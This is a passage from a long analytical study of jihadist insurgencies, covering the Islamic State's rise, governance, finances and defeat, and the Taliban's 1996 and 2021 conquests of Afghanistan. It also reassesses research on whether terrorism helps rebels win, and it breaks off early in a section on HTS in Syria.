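Al-Qaeda in Iraq and several smaller Sunni groups declared an "Islamic State of Iraq" in October 2006. They named a cabinet that included a minister for agriculture and fisheries, but they held little ground securely. They had made enemies of many Sunni tribes by killing sheikhs and taking over smuggling routes. Tribal militias, many of them paid by the United States, joined American and Iraqi troops in driving the group out of most of Iraq by 2009. Its two top leaders died in a raid in April 2010, and that June the American commander in Iraq said about 80 percent of its 42 most senior figures were dead or in custody.

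Records that American forces captured in Anbar, a mostly Sunni province west of Baghdad, help explain how the group survived at all. It raised most of its money inside Iraq, much of it by selling stolen goods, and paid an ordinary fighter about $41 a month plus an allowance for each dependant. Because pay was so low, the group could fund itself through theft and extortion without a foreign sponsor.

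The Islamic State kept an underground network in and around Mosul, a mostly Sunni city of about two million people in northern Iraq, where it extorted money from businesses and organised bombings. In Anbar it assassinated people who had fought against it. It expanded into Syria after civil war began there in 2011, but in 2013 it split with its Syrian branch, which later became HTS. In July 2013 it broke hundreds of prisoners out of Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, and so recovered many of its experienced men.

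### The fall of Mosul

Many Sunnis had reason to dislike the Iraqi government. *Factors behind the fall of Mosul to ISIL (Daesh) in 2014* (Strachan, 2017) traces their anger to the American-led invasion of 2003, after which the new authorities dissolved the army and barred many members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs. In 2013 the government of Nuri al-Maliki, a Shia, repressed Sunni protests in Anbar. Many people in Mosul accused the city's commander, Mahdi Gharawi, of murder and extortion. American officials had wanted him tried for torture years before, according to a Reuters investigation (Parker, Coles and Salman, 2014).

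Several hundred fighters drove in from the desert in pickup trucks and attacked Mosul before dawn on 6 June 2014. They did not expect to capture the city. One of them later told a friend that they had hoped to hold a neighbourhood for several hours. Over the next few days their numbers grew to more than 2,000.

The city had almost 25,000 soldiers and police on paper, but local officials put the real number at 10,000 at best. Only about 500 of one brigade's 2,500 listed men were in its barracks. Some of the missing were "ghost soldiers", who gave their officers half their pay and stayed at home. The tanks had gone to Anbar, where more than 6,000 soldiers had already died and another 12,000 had deserted.

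Even so, the defenders may have outnumbered the attackers by about five to one, so the shortage of men can't fully explain the collapse. Maliki twice refused Kurdish offers of reinforcements. Two senior generals arrived from Baghdad, took command and sacked a divisional commander during the battle. On the night of 9 June the two generals withdrew across the river in a convoy. Their soldiers assumed they were fleeing, and within a couple of hours most of the army division in the east of the city had deserted.

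Much of this account comes from Gharawi, who was facing a possible death sentence and had a strong motive to blame his superiors. The army's chief of staff supported him on several points, including the lack of troops and the refusal of Kurdish help. Parker and colleagues report that sleeper cells emerged during the battle and that many residents rallied to them. The soldiers had lived with assassinations for years in a city that mostly resented them, and when they saw a convoy retreating, they must have thought the battle was lost.

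The hollow Iraqi army was probably a more immediate cause of Mosul's fall than Sunni resentment, which doesn't explain the timing. Sunnis had been angry since 2003, and some of the tribal organisations that helped the Islamic State back into Anbar in 2014 had fought against it a few years earlier. The army's weakness also made the group look stronger than it was. It advanced to within 95 miles of Baghdad in two days but stalled at the edge of the mainly Sunni areas. By then it had captured enormous quantities of equipment. DW quotes the next prime minister as saying this included 2,300 armoured Humvees.

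### Departments, courts and taxes

On 29 June 2014 the Islamic State declared its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, caliph, or ruler of all Muslims. It governed through departments called *diwans*, for areas such as education, health, natural resources and war booty. It usually kept the existing clerks and engineers and ordered them back to work. The Iraqi government kept paying civil servants in Mosul until the middle of 2015, much as the Sri Lankan government had done in LTTE territory, and the Islamic State took a share of their salaries.

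The Islamic State's courts tried crimes and settled debts and land disputes. Some residents liked them because they were quick and hard to bribe, at least at first. The courts also ordered beheadings and amputations, and a separate religious police flogged people for smoking or wearing the wrong clothes. Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, had no rights under this system. The Islamic State killed thousands of them and sold women and girls as slaves.

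The main tax was *zakat*, a religious levy of 2.5 percent on savings and merchandise and 5 to 10 percent on crops. Residents also paid for electricity and water, drivers paid tolls, and Christians who stayed had to pay a special tax. The group sold crude oil at the wellhead to traders, who took it to small refineries or smuggled it out. Some of the smuggled oil went to areas held by the Syrian government, which the group was fighting.

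Mara Revkin, an American legal scholar and political scientist, found that the Islamic State's taxes were as common in Syrian districts with oil as in those without. She attributed this to the group's ideology and the cost of the war. Weiner shows in *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation* that the group also raised taxes when oil prices fell. Its ideology may explain why it taxed everywhere, while its need for money may explain how much it took.

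The researcher Aymenn al-Tamimi published a leaked set of Islamic State accounts for Deir ez-Zor, an oil province in eastern Syria, covering one month around the start of 2015. If the document is genuine, the group took in about $8.4 million there, of which 45 percent came from confiscated property, 28 percent from oil and gas, and 24 percent from taxes. Fighters' pay accounted for 44 percent of spending and public services for 18 percent. Confiscation is a bad way to fund a government for long because the same property can be seized only once. To keep that income up, the group had to conquer new places or seize property from more of the people it already ruled.

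Revkin and Ahram (2020) treat Islamic State rule as a purported social contract and compare how the rebels and civilians saw it. They sort civilian responses into exit, voice and loyalty, or roughly leaving, complaining and going along with it. Revkin also surveyed more than 1,400 people in Mosul in 2018. Those who thought services and security had improved under the Islamic State were more likely to have stayed. However, people needed money and luck to leave, and in 2018 it was risky to say anything good about the group, so the survey doesn't precisely measure how many people had welcomed it.

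The European Institute of Peace gives a harsher account of north-east Syria, where it says the Islamic State mainly extracted wealth and invested little. Once the group came under heavy attack, it stopped providing local services and spent its oil and tax money on the war. Residents who had liked its courts in 2014 could reasonably have felt cheated by 2016.

### How large the state was

Estimates of the Islamic State's size vary a good deal.

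| Measure | Date | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory in Iraq and Syria | Late 2014 to early 2015 | About 90,000 km² | Just over 100,000 km² |
| Population | 2014–2015 | 2.8 million | About 11 million |
| Annual revenue | 2015 | $1 billion | $2.4 billion |

The estimates vary partly because they count different areas. Much of the territory was desert that nobody effectively controlled. The low population figure covers only the core areas where the group could reliably collect taxes, while the high one covers everywhere it held at its peak.

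The US Treasury estimated that the Islamic State had $1 billion in revenue, half from taxes and half from oil. In a typical country the government collects about 17 percent of national output in tax. If the Islamic State did the same, $500 million in taxes would mean an economy of about $2.9 billion, or roughly $550 to $1,050 for each of the 2.8 to 5.3 million people in areas where it could tax. Before the war, people there had probably produced over $2,000 each. The gap probably arose partly because the economy collapsed, partly because the group was bad at collecting taxes, and partly because many taxpayers fled.

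Whatever the exact figure, the group was far poorer than its enemies. Iraq spent $9.5 billion on its armed forces in 2014, and Saudi Arabia spent about $80 billion.

### What territory exposed it to

Holding territory gave the Islamic State money and recruits, but it also gave its enemies things to attack. In 2009 the group was a network of men in ordinary houses in Mosul, with little for an air force to hit. By 2015 it had oil wells, training camps, courthouses and stores of cash. The United States stepped up attacks on the group's oil business that autumn and destroyed 116 tanker trucks in a single day in November. In January 2016 it bombed a building in Mosul where the group kept cash, and at about the same time the group halved its fighters' pay. By July 2016 American officials thought the group's revenue had fallen to about $440 million a year.

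The Islamic State couldn't easily go back to guerrilla warfare while keeping its state. Guerrillas survive by leaving when a stronger force arrives, but a government that leaves loses its taxes and its claim to be a government. The group had to defend towns in open, flat country against Kurdish forces to the north, the Syrian government and other rebels to the west, and Iraq to the east.

The Islamic State had no sponsor to replace its losses. Captured Humvees came without spare parts or trained mechanics, so they gradually became useless. Because no state recognised the group, it couldn't borrow abroad, buy heavy weapons openly or sell oil at the world price. The FLN's army could wait safely in Tunisia and Morocco while France lost patience, but the Islamic State claimed its neighbours' territory, which gave them reason not to shelter it.

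The Islamic State's enemies disliked one another intensely. Turkey regarded the main Syrian Kurdish militia as a terrorist group, the United States supported that militia, and Iran armed Iraqi militias that had fought American troops a few years earlier. They never formed a single alliance and didn't need one, because each could attack from its own side and the Islamic State had too few men to stop them all.

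### Mosul, Raqqa and Baghouz

The Islamic State had taken Mosul from a demoralised army in four days, but Iraq needed nine months to retake it. The offensive began on 17 October 2016 with about 100,000 soldiers, police, Kurdish fighters and militiamen. They faced several thousand defenders who were willing to die there and had spent two years digging tunnels and preparing car bombs. The eastern half of the city fell in January 2017. The fighting in the narrow streets of the old city, in the west, lasted until July and killed thousands of civilians.

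Raqqa, the group's main city in Syria, fell more quickly. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led force with American air support, attacked in June 2017 and captured the city in October. By then bombing and shelling had ruined most of it. At the end, a convoy took several hundred fighters and their families out under a local agreement. Meanwhile the Syrian army, with Russian and Iranian help, was advancing from the west.

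The Islamic State's last territory was around Baghouz, a village on the Euphrates near the Iraqi border. The SDF paused its attack several times in early 2019 because so many people were coming out. Eventually tens of thousands left, including many wives and children of fighters. The SDF announced the capture of Baghouz on 23 March. American special forces found Baghdadi in north-west Syria that October, and he blew himself up.

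### Did the group create its own enemies?

In *Rules for Rebels*, Abrahms argues that the Islamic State caused its own defeat by attacking civilians and boasting about the attacks, which united the world against it. The opposing view is that any group that seized a third of Iraq and threatened Baghdad would have faced much the same enemies, however it behaved.

The order of events suggests that the Islamic State's expansion started the war against it. Iran began helping Baghdad within days of the fall of Mosul. American air strikes began on 8 August 2014, when the group was advancing on Erbil, the Iraqi Kurdish capital, where American diplomats and soldiers worked. The group released its video of the murder of the American journalist James Foley eleven days after the strikes began. It made its best-known call for attacks in the West in September, and its gunmen killed 130 people in Paris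 more than a year after that. Parker and colleagues also say that the loss of Mosul pushed Western and Gulf states into air strikes.

But ideology influenced where the group expanded and what it did there. President Barack Obama said the first strikes were meant to protect Americans in Erbil and the Yazidis whom the group had trapped on Mount Sinjar. The group was killing and enslaving Yazidis because its doctrine classed them as pagans. A less fanatical group might have left the Yazidis alone, stopped short of Erbil and kept Mosul for longer. It might also have found a sponsor, which was almost impossible for the Islamic State because its caliph claimed authority over every Muslim ruler.

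The attacks abroad seem to have mattered more for how long the coalition fought. Jordan intensified its bombing after the group burned a captured Jordanian pilot to death, and Britain extended its air strikes to Syria less than three weeks after the Paris attacks. Killing Gandhi had similarly hurt the LTTE, since India later helped Sri Lanka find the Tigers' supply ships. Expansion alone would probably have brought in Iran and American aircraft, but the two governments might have settled for containing a group that threatened only its neighbours. After Paris, few Western governments would have accepted an Islamic State of any size.

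### Where the group stands in late 2026

The Islamic State still exists, but it has lost its core territory, and its leaders have lost much of their control over the group. In August 2026 a United Nations official told the Security Council that military pressure had reduced the leadership's ability to direct operations and "significantly constrained" the group in Iraq, according to The National's *ISIS remains serious threat despite years of global counterterrorism, UN warns* (2026). Its West African branch is now its most active and has been acquiring commercial drones.

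In January 2026, Syrian government troops took over al-Hol, a large camp for people with suspected family ties to the Islamic State. Soon afterwards, *UN official warns of rising ISIS attacks worldwide* (Massoud, 2026) reported that Syrian camps and detention facilities held more than 26,000 people, most of them children. Al-Hol closed in February, and nobody seems to know where thousands of its former residents are.

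*Islamic State in Middle East and Asia* (Garofalo, 2026) describes the group in October 2026 as a "post-territorial" insurgency of largely autonomous cells that carry out a limited number of attacks. In Iraq and Syria, this resembles its position around 2010, four years before it captured Mosul.

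## The Taliban's two conquests of Afghanistan, 1994–2021

The Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996, lost it in November 2001 and took it back in August 2021. Like the Islamic State, they governed a large territory and lost it to local ground forces with American air support. Unlike the Islamic State, they had a friendly neighbour to retreat to, and their leaders crossed into Pakistan and rebuilt the movement there.

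### The appeal of order

The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the Communist government it had supported fell in April 1992. The mujahideen, the Islamic rebel groups that had fought the Soviets, then fought one another for Kabul and killed thousands of its people with rockets and shells. Much of the south had no government. Around Kandahar, the largest southern city, rival commanders each held a few streets or a stretch of road, and their men robbed, kidnapped and raped with little fear of punishment. They also hung chains across the roads, sometimes only a few kilometres apart, and charged truck drivers a toll at each one.

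The Taliban (the word means "students") formed near Kandahar in 1994 under Mullah Mohammed Omar, a village preacher who had lost an eye in the war against the Soviets. They wanted to impose a severe form of Islamic law, but at first people mainly noticed that they took down the chains across the roads and disarmed the gunmen. Traders gave them money to keep the roads open. They captured Kandahar in November 1994 after a few days of light fighting. By February 1995 they held about a third of the country's provinces and had reached the edge of Kabul.

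The order the Taliban imposed appealed most to people who had suffered under the commanders and who shared the Taliban's language and customs. Nearly all the Taliban were Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group, and they advanced fastest in the Pashtun south. They took Herat, a mainly Persian-speaking city in the west, in September 1995, and many residents saw them as occupiers. Their popularity also helped them little against a proper army. Ahmad Shah Massoud, the Tajik commander who defended Kabul, drove them back from the city in March 1995.

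### Pakistani help and purchased defections

Pakistan wanted a friendly government in Kabul and a safe road to Central Asia. It had previously supported Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a rebel leader who spent years bombarding Kabul without taking it. The Taliban looked more promising, especially after they freed a Pakistani truck convoy that commanders had seized near Kandahar. Pakistan sent fuel, ammunition and military advisers, though it denied arming the Taliban, and religious schools in Pakistan sent thousands of students to fight. Saudi Arabia gave money.

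The Taliban used some of their money to buy commanders. A man who controlled a valley with 200 fighters could resist and perhaps die, or take a payment and keep some of his influence. Every commander who changed sides left his neighbour more exposed, so the neighbour usually settled for less. In September 1996 the governor in Jalalabad, the main city between Kabul and the Pakistani border, left without much of a fight, reportedly after a bribe of $10 million. The Taliban reached Kabul within about two weeks. Massoud withdrew north on the night of 26 September to avoid encirclement, and the Taliban entered the capital and hanged the last Communist president, Mohammad Najibullah.

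Commanders who had sold their loyalty once could do so again. In May 1997 an Uzbek general, Abdul Malik, turned against his own leader and let the Taliban into Mazar-i-Sharif, the main northern city. When the Taliban began disarming local fighters, Malik and the residents turned on them, killing hundreds and capturing thousands. The Taliban returned in August 1998 and massacred members of the Hazara minority. By 2001 they controlled perhaps 90 percent of the country, but only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had recognised them.

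### Recovery from Pakistan

The United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, after the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden. The Taliban lost Kandahar, their last city, in December. Many of their allies had deserted as quickly as they had joined. "Everyone flipped their cards overnight," the retired American general David Barno recalled in SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). SIGAR, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, audited US spending there.

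The Taliban's leaders settled around Quetta, in south-western Pakistan. Pakistan was officially an American ally, but its army kept the Taliban as insurance against Indian influence in Kabul. The United States could not press Pakistan too hard, because many American supplies reached Afghanistan through Pakistani ports and roads. The Afghan–Pakistani border was also harder to close than the border between Algeria and Tunisia, where the French had cut off the FLN with an electrified fence. It runs for about 2,600 kilometres, much of it through mountains, and fighters could rest in Pakistan over the winter and return in the spring.

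The Americans also made it easier for the Taliban to recruit. They worked with some of the commanders the Taliban had driven out, and these men used American troops against personal rivals, including former Taliban who had gone home to farm. By 2006 the Taliban were fighting large battles in the south.

President Barack Obama sent reinforcements from late 2009, bringing American forces to about 100,000. Jackson and Weigand (2019) argue that the surge only escalated the conflict. The Taliban did not split under the pressure, or after Omar's death in 2013, which they hid for more than two years. After the extra troops left, the number of districts the Taliban controlled or influenced doubled between 2015 and 2018.

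Without refuge in Pakistan, the Taliban's leaders would have had to hide in Afghan villages while American special forces raided them night after night. Some might have survived, as the Islamic State did in Mosul, but they could hardly have run a national organisation.

### Courts, taxes and other people's schools

The researcher Ashley Jackson interviewed more than 160 people, including Taliban fighters, officials and civilians, for *Life Under the Taliban Shadow Government* (2018). By then Taliban commissions were handling finance, health, education, justice and taxation, with a chain of command from the leaders in Pakistan down to individual villages.

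Taliban courts usually came first. State courts were slow and often demanded bribes, so a farmer with a land dispute could wait years for a decision that nobody enforced. A Taliban judge might settle it in days, and the loser usually obeyed because Taliban gunmen were nearby. In *Everyday negotiations with the Taliban insurgency* (2023), Jackson calls the general method "creeping coercion", in which the Taliban gained influence in village after village through violence and a few services, mainly justice, and then imposed more and more rules.

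The Taliban taxed harvests, usually at about 10 percent, and charged trucks to use the roads. They generally left the government and foreign donors to pay for schools and teachers, but Taliban inspectors checked whether the teachers turned up, vetted the textbooks and decided how long girls could attend. As in Tamil Tiger territory, the government kept paying, so the Taliban could claim credit for schools that had cost them almost nothing.

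Villagers still had some influence over the Taliban, who needed their compliance, as Jackson found in *Negotiating Survival*, which draws on over 400 interviews with Taliban and civilians. Elders might persuade a local commander to reopen a clinic or leave an aid project alone, because he would have to live among them afterwards. A village that paid Taliban taxes and used Taliban courts could therefore be bargaining for its safety without wanting the Taliban to take Kabul.

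### What the surveys found

The Asia Foundation, an American non-profit, surveyed Afghans almost every year. In 2009, about 56 percent of respondents expressed some sympathy with armed opposition groups. In 2019, when the foundation asked about the Taliban specifically, 85 percent said they had no sympathy at all and about 13 percent said they had some.

The change in wording makes the two years hard to compare. Interviewers also couldn't safely reach many Taliban districts, and people in government-held towns had good reason not to praise the Taliban to a stranger. Support was probably higher than 13 percent, but the error would have to be enormous for a majority to have supported the Taliban.

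The Taliban didn't need majority support. In a country with well over 15 million adults, 13 percent is about two million people, and most estimates put the Taliban's full-time fighters at between 60,000 and 100,000. They also needed everyone else not to resist. Few Afghans seem to have wanted a Taliban government, but by 2021 not many were willing to fight and die for the existing one.

### An army that needed American contractors

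The United States spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan army and police. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, criticises it for modelling them on the American military, which depends on aircraft, computers and a complicated supply system, even though Afghanistan was one of the poorest countries in the world. Afghan troops did most of the fighting in the later years, but Americans and foreign contractors provided much of the air support, intelligence, transport and maintenance.

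This dependence grew when the United States replaced the Afghan air force's helicopters. Afghan mechanics knew the Soviet-designed Mi-17 and could do most of the work on it, and in 2017 American advisers expected them to be able to do all of it by 2019. But Washington was already replacing the Mi-17 with the American Black Hawk, partly because of its quarrel with Russia over Crimea. The change pushed the air force's expected date of self-sufficiency back to at least 2030.

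The army and police depended heavily on the air force because they had spread their men across thousands of checkpoints, many of which they could supply only by air. American officers had urged the government for years to abandon the most exposed checkpoints. President Ashraf Ghani and other Afghan leaders resisted because they feared they would seem to be giving up land, especially in areas where ethnic minorities lived.

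Contractors also ran the computer system that recorded what was in the warehouses. The Americans limited Afghan access to it because they reasonably feared theft. When the contractors left, Afghan officials had ammunition and spare parts but no good way to find them.

### Soldiers on paper

In 2021 the army and police had about 300,000 members on their books. Many were "ghost soldiers", as in Iraq before the fall of Mosul, though here they were often men who had died or deserted, or invented names. Former officials told SIGAR and other interviewers that far fewer were actually serving.

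| Force | On the books or believed to exist | Later estimate or count | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army and police | About 300,000 | 60,000 at most | Khalid Payenda, former finance minister |
| Army and police | About 300,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 at most | Atta Mohammad Noor, former governor of Balkh |
| Afghan Local Police | 17,000 | 6,000 | Masoud Andarabi, former interior minister |
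| Police defending Kandahar city | 14,000 | 700 | An Afghan official, through a journalist |

If Payenda was right, the government's real force was no larger than the Taliban's. Other former officers disagreed. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army in Helmand province in 2021, said that a new computerised payroll had largely solved the problem in the army. SIGAR checked 175,195 of the payroll's records and found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, together less than 5 percent. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the check would have missed a soldier with a genuine identity card who had deserted while his commander kept collecting his pay.

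Even the real soldiers often could not fight. Many had gone months without pay. Corrupt officers and contractors skimmed off food and fuel, and soldiers guarding remote checkpoints could not help defend a city 200 kilometres away. The Taliban had fewer men on paper than the government, but could choose where to concentrate them.

### The Doha agreement

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops and contractors by May 2021. In return, the Taliban promised not to attack the United States or let others do so from Afghanistan, and to begin talks with the Afghan government. That government had no part in the negotiations, but under American pressure it released 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 of its own people. Sadat told SIGAR that most of those freed were commanders and group leaders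 who could quickly raise men in their home districts. One of them led the attack on Lashkar Gah, the capital of Helmand, in July 2021.

American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. Almost half of the 2020 strikes took place in the two months before the agreement, and the monthly rate afterwards was about 86 percent lower than in 2019. According to Sadat, American aircraft would now attack only Taliban who were shooting within 150 metres of a checkpoint. Another official remembered the distance as 500 metres. The Taliban could stop firing when the aircraft arrived, wait for them to leave to refuel, and start again. SIGAR could not confirm the rules because the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

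The government in Kabul had also ordered the Afghan army to stay on the defensive, hoping to help the talks along, while Taliban attacks rose by 45 percent compared with 2019. Life improved in places the Taliban already held because the air strikes and night raids had mostly stopped, and residents of Wardak, a province near Kabul, told a journalist how happy they were about the change. In contested areas, the police stayed in their bases and fired out of them more or less at random.

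Ghani never quite believed the Americans would leave. They had signed a security agreement in 2014 that ran until at least 2024, and they had helped rescue the cities of Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018. In April 2021 his intelligence service warned him that President Joe Biden was about to announce a complete withdrawal. The vice-president told Ghani that this was an American plot, and Ghani ignored the warning. Biden made the announcement five days later.

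### Surrender by negotiation

The Taliban took most districts in 2021 through deals. Elders, officials or relatives would contact the commander of an outpost and offer to spare him and his men and give them money for the journey home if they left their weapons behind. At least 200 soldiers surrendered at bases in Baghlan province in May, and 26 outposts and bases in four other provinces surrendered after private negotiations.

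These offers met the conditions Schelling set for a successful threat. The soldiers could see that the Taliban surrounded them, they knew exactly what the Taliban wanted, and they had reason to think compliance would keep them alive, because others had gone home unharmed. The Taliban kept their word often enough for the deals to continue, but not always. That June, they killed about two dozen special forces soldiers in Faryab province, and a video later appeared to show them shooting some who were trying to surrender.

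Each surrender made the next more likely, even if nobody's opinion of the Taliban changed. The Taliban gained weapons and could move the besiegers to another outpost. The soldiers there saw the surrender on their phones and had to reconsider whether help would come. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, wrote that many Afghan fighters fight only as long as "they are paid and as long as they believe they can win."

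According to Sadat, 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of service within months of the contractors' departure. On 2 July the Americans left Bagram, their largest base, at night. Afghan officers said the Americans had not told the new Afghan commander. Kirby, the Pentagon spokesman, said that senior officials had known about the departure, but the soldiers outside had not.

By late July the Taliban held about half of the district centres, but many people still expected the cities to hold out. Prospect describes a family in Lashkar Gah who heard in June that the Taliban were coming, at a time when everyone agreed the group could not defeat the government.

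### Ten days in August

The Taliban captured Zaranj, a provincial capital near the Iranian border, on 6 August. Over the next nine days they took 32 more of the 34 provinces. The northern cities fell early, although the north had resisted the Taliban most strongly in the 1990s. Ghani had spent years weakening the north's strongmen, whom he considered corrupt and dangerous. In 2021 he called on local militias to help, but their leaders said he had sent them hardly any weapons or money. His national security adviser replied that arming warlords could have started another civil war and that the militia leaders had exaggerated their strength. Several of those leaders were among the first to flee, which gives his argument some support.

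The government had also replaced 100 district police chiefs with special forces officers. Some of the old chiefs were criminals, but they knew the local families and could call on them for men. The analyst Timor Sharan told SIGAR that the districts collapsed more because of this change than because of the army's failures. He said the police were doing most of the fighting by then.

Herat and Kandahar fell around 12 and 13 August, and Mazar-i-Sharif on the 14th. Ghani flew out of Kabul on the 15th, and the Taliban entered the palace the same day. A squadron commander had arrived on the 14th with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the capital. He said that once the president had gone, anyone who could fly an aircraft fled to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. Panjshir, the last province, held out until early September.

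The Afghan army put up little resistance in many places, but some units fought until they ran out of ammunition. In Lashkar Gah the defenders held out for about two weeks. VOA, the American government broadcaster, was unfair to such units when it wrote that the army had crumbled "without offering any significant resistance".

### Taliban strength and government weakness

The best-known account that stresses the Taliban's strength is *The American War in Afghanistan* (2021) by Carter Malkasian, a historian who advised American commanders there. He argues that the Taliban fought for Islam and against foreign occupation, two ideas close to what it meant to be Afghan. The government lived on foreign money and fought beside foreign troops, so it had nothing comparable to offer. Malkasian told SIGAR that other Afghans would fight bravely for their homes and villages, but for little else.

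Differences in recruitment and supply explain why some men held out for years and others didn't. Taliban fighters usually served with brothers and cousins, and many went without regular pay. The scholar Antonio Giustozzi described families who kept their clever sons at school and sent the idle one to the government army for the salary. But more than 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police died in the war, so they weren't simply unwilling to fight. They fought worse when aircraft, food and pay stopped coming.

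Najibullah's government is a harder case for Malkasian's argument. It had fought beside Soviet troops against American-armed rebels who also claimed to be defending Islam from foreigners, yet it lasted more than three years after the Soviet withdrawal. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield attributes this largely to Najibullah's leadership and contrasts him with Ghani, for whom "literally nobody" would die. But Moscow also kept sending weapons, fuel and food until the end of 1991, and Najibullah fell within four months of losing them. The rebels he faced also fought each other constantly, whereas the Taliban stayed together. A defender of Malkasian could add that the Soviet departure had removed the occupation as a grievance, while the Americans were still leaving in 2021.

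The loss of mechanics and aircraft contributed more to Ghani's fall than the loss of money, since Washington was still promising him billions of dollars that summer. What every commander inferred from the withdrawal about who was likely to win also mattered more than money. SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the decision to withdraw the "single most important factor", according to VOA. SIGAR's 2023 report lists it first among six short-term causes and adds eight that had developed over two decades, including corruption and badly trained advisers.

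One case is not enough to separate fourteen causes, and much of the evidence comes from former officials who had reasons to blame Ghani, the Americans or one another. The timing of the collapse is more helpful. In 2019, Afghan officials were reporting recaptured territory. Between then and August 2021, American support and the soldiers' expectations changed far more than the Taliban's strength did. Government weakness therefore seems to explain the timing and speed of the republic's fall better than Taliban strength does. Bashar al-Assad's army in Syria collapsed at a similar speed in 2024.

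The Taliban's strength, more than the republic's weakness, explains why they were the ones to replace it in 2021. They were a single organisation ready to take over, with one leader, their own judges and tax collectors, and men in every province. Their years in Pakistan had helped to preserve that strength. By contrast, Najibullah's fall in 1992 had left Kabul to half a dozen armed parties and started a new war.

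### Recounting Fortna's 24 groups

Fortna found no outright victory by January 2015 among the 24 rebel groups she coded as using terrorism. She coded the Taliban of the 1990s as not using terrorism and the Taliban who fought after 2001 as using it. Their 1996 victory therefore falls in her comparison group, while their 2021 victory is a win for one of the 24. The earlier coding is debatable because Taliban rockets killed civilians in Kabul in 1995 and 1996. If she had classed that campaign as terrorism, her published results would have included a victory by a group that used it.

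None of the other 23 groups appears to have taken over a country since. HTS, which took over Syria, formed after her data end. Two prominent groups that had bombed civilians in the same period gave up their wars. The FARC in Colombia signed a peace agreement in 2016, and the PKK in Turkey announced in 2025 that it would disband.

The new count is one victory in 24, or 4 percent. By the same standard as before, this rules out success rates above about 18 percent, while the old count ruled out rates above about 12 percent. Terrorist groups still win far less often than Pape suggested, but it is now harder to show that they do worse than other rebels. The earlier example assumed that 8 of the 80 comparison groups had won. If that were so and terrorism made no difference, a random 24 of all 104 groups would include at most one of the nine winners about 34 percent of the time. The equivalent figure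 was 11 percent when the 24 had no victory. A full update would also have to check the 80 groups for new victories.

One victory is also not enough evidence that terrorism helped. The Taliban bombed markets, mosques and offices for years, and in January 2018 they killed about 100 people in Kabul with a bomb hidden in an ambulance. Such attacks showed that the government couldn't protect its capital. They may also have made Washington wearier of the war, although the Americans were losing soldiers mostly to roadside bombs and ambushes, which count as guerrilla warfare rather than terrorism.

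The Taliban's attacks on civilians don't fit the timing of their victory very well. They carried out fewer mass-casualty bombings in the cities after the Doha agreement, and they took the country relying on sieges, negotiated surrenders and targeted assassinations, including those of air force pilots. Bombing crowds would have made it harder to convince a garrison that surrender was safe. There is also little sign that the attacks won public support, as Polo and González suggest terrorism can, since most Afghans told interviewers by 2019 that they had no sympathy with the Taliban.

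Fortna concluded that terrorism helps rebels survive rather than win, but rebels facing a government with a foreign protector can win by surviving until the protector leaves. Bombing may have helped the Taliban survive that long, but their sanctuary in Pakistan and the taxes they collected seem much more likely to have done so. Terrorism was therefore probably not a main cause of their victory.

### The Taliban in power

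Five years after their return, the Taliban govern the whole country. Their supreme leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, rules by decree from Kandahar and holds no elections. Prospect reports from Helmand that the law bars women from almost every aspect of public life. The Taliban have closed secondary schools and universities to girls and women, including in places where local elders had negotiated to keep girls' schools open. Villagers have less to bargain with now that no rival government is competing for their loyalty.

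Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government in July 2025. China accepted a Taliban ambassador in 2024 without formally recognising the government, and most other governments that deal with Kabul have not recognised it either. Also in July 2025, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Akhundzada and the Taliban's chief justice over the persecution of women and girls.

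Relations with Pakistan have become hostile. Pakistan accuses the Taliban of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate group that is fighting the Pakistani government from across the border. In October 2025 Pakistani aircraft bombed targets in Afghanistan, and the two armies fought along the frontier until Qatar and Turkey arranged a ceasefire.

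## Syria and Mali, 2012–2026: one jihadist group in power, another outside the capital

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) took Damascus on 8 December 2024, after a twelve-day offensive. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, has governed Syria since, and by the end of August 2026 the United States had taken both Syria and HTS off its terrorism lists. Over the same two years Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's branch in the western Sahel, has tried to bring down Mali's military government. It has killed the defence minister and caused severe fuel shortages in Bamako, the capital, but in early December 2026 the government still held the city.

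### Leaving al-Qaeda

Sharaa, a Syrian, fought with al-Qaeda in Iraq. In 2011 the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, sent him home to start a branch, which announced itself as the Nusra Front in January 2012. That December the US State Department said Nusra had claimed nearly 600 attacks in about a year, more than 40 of them suicide attacks.

In April 2013 Baghdadi declared Nusra part of his own organisation, which was about to become the Islamic State. Sharaa refused and swore loyalty to al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, instead. The French journalist Wassim Nasr recalls Sharaa saying that most of his fighters had left for the Islamic State and that he needed al-Qaeda's name to keep the rest. Nasr gave this account in an interview with CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point.

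Within three years the name was giving Russia and the United States a reason to bomb his men, and other rebels a reason not to merge with them. Sharaa announced a break with al-Qaeda in July 2016 (Al-Monitor (2026) also dates it to that year), and in January 2017 he joined with several smaller groups to form HTS. American officials dismissed the break as a change of name. There was better evidence of it in 2020, when HTS shut the bases of Hurras al-Din, a rival group set up by Zawahiri's loyalists, and arrested several of its commanders.

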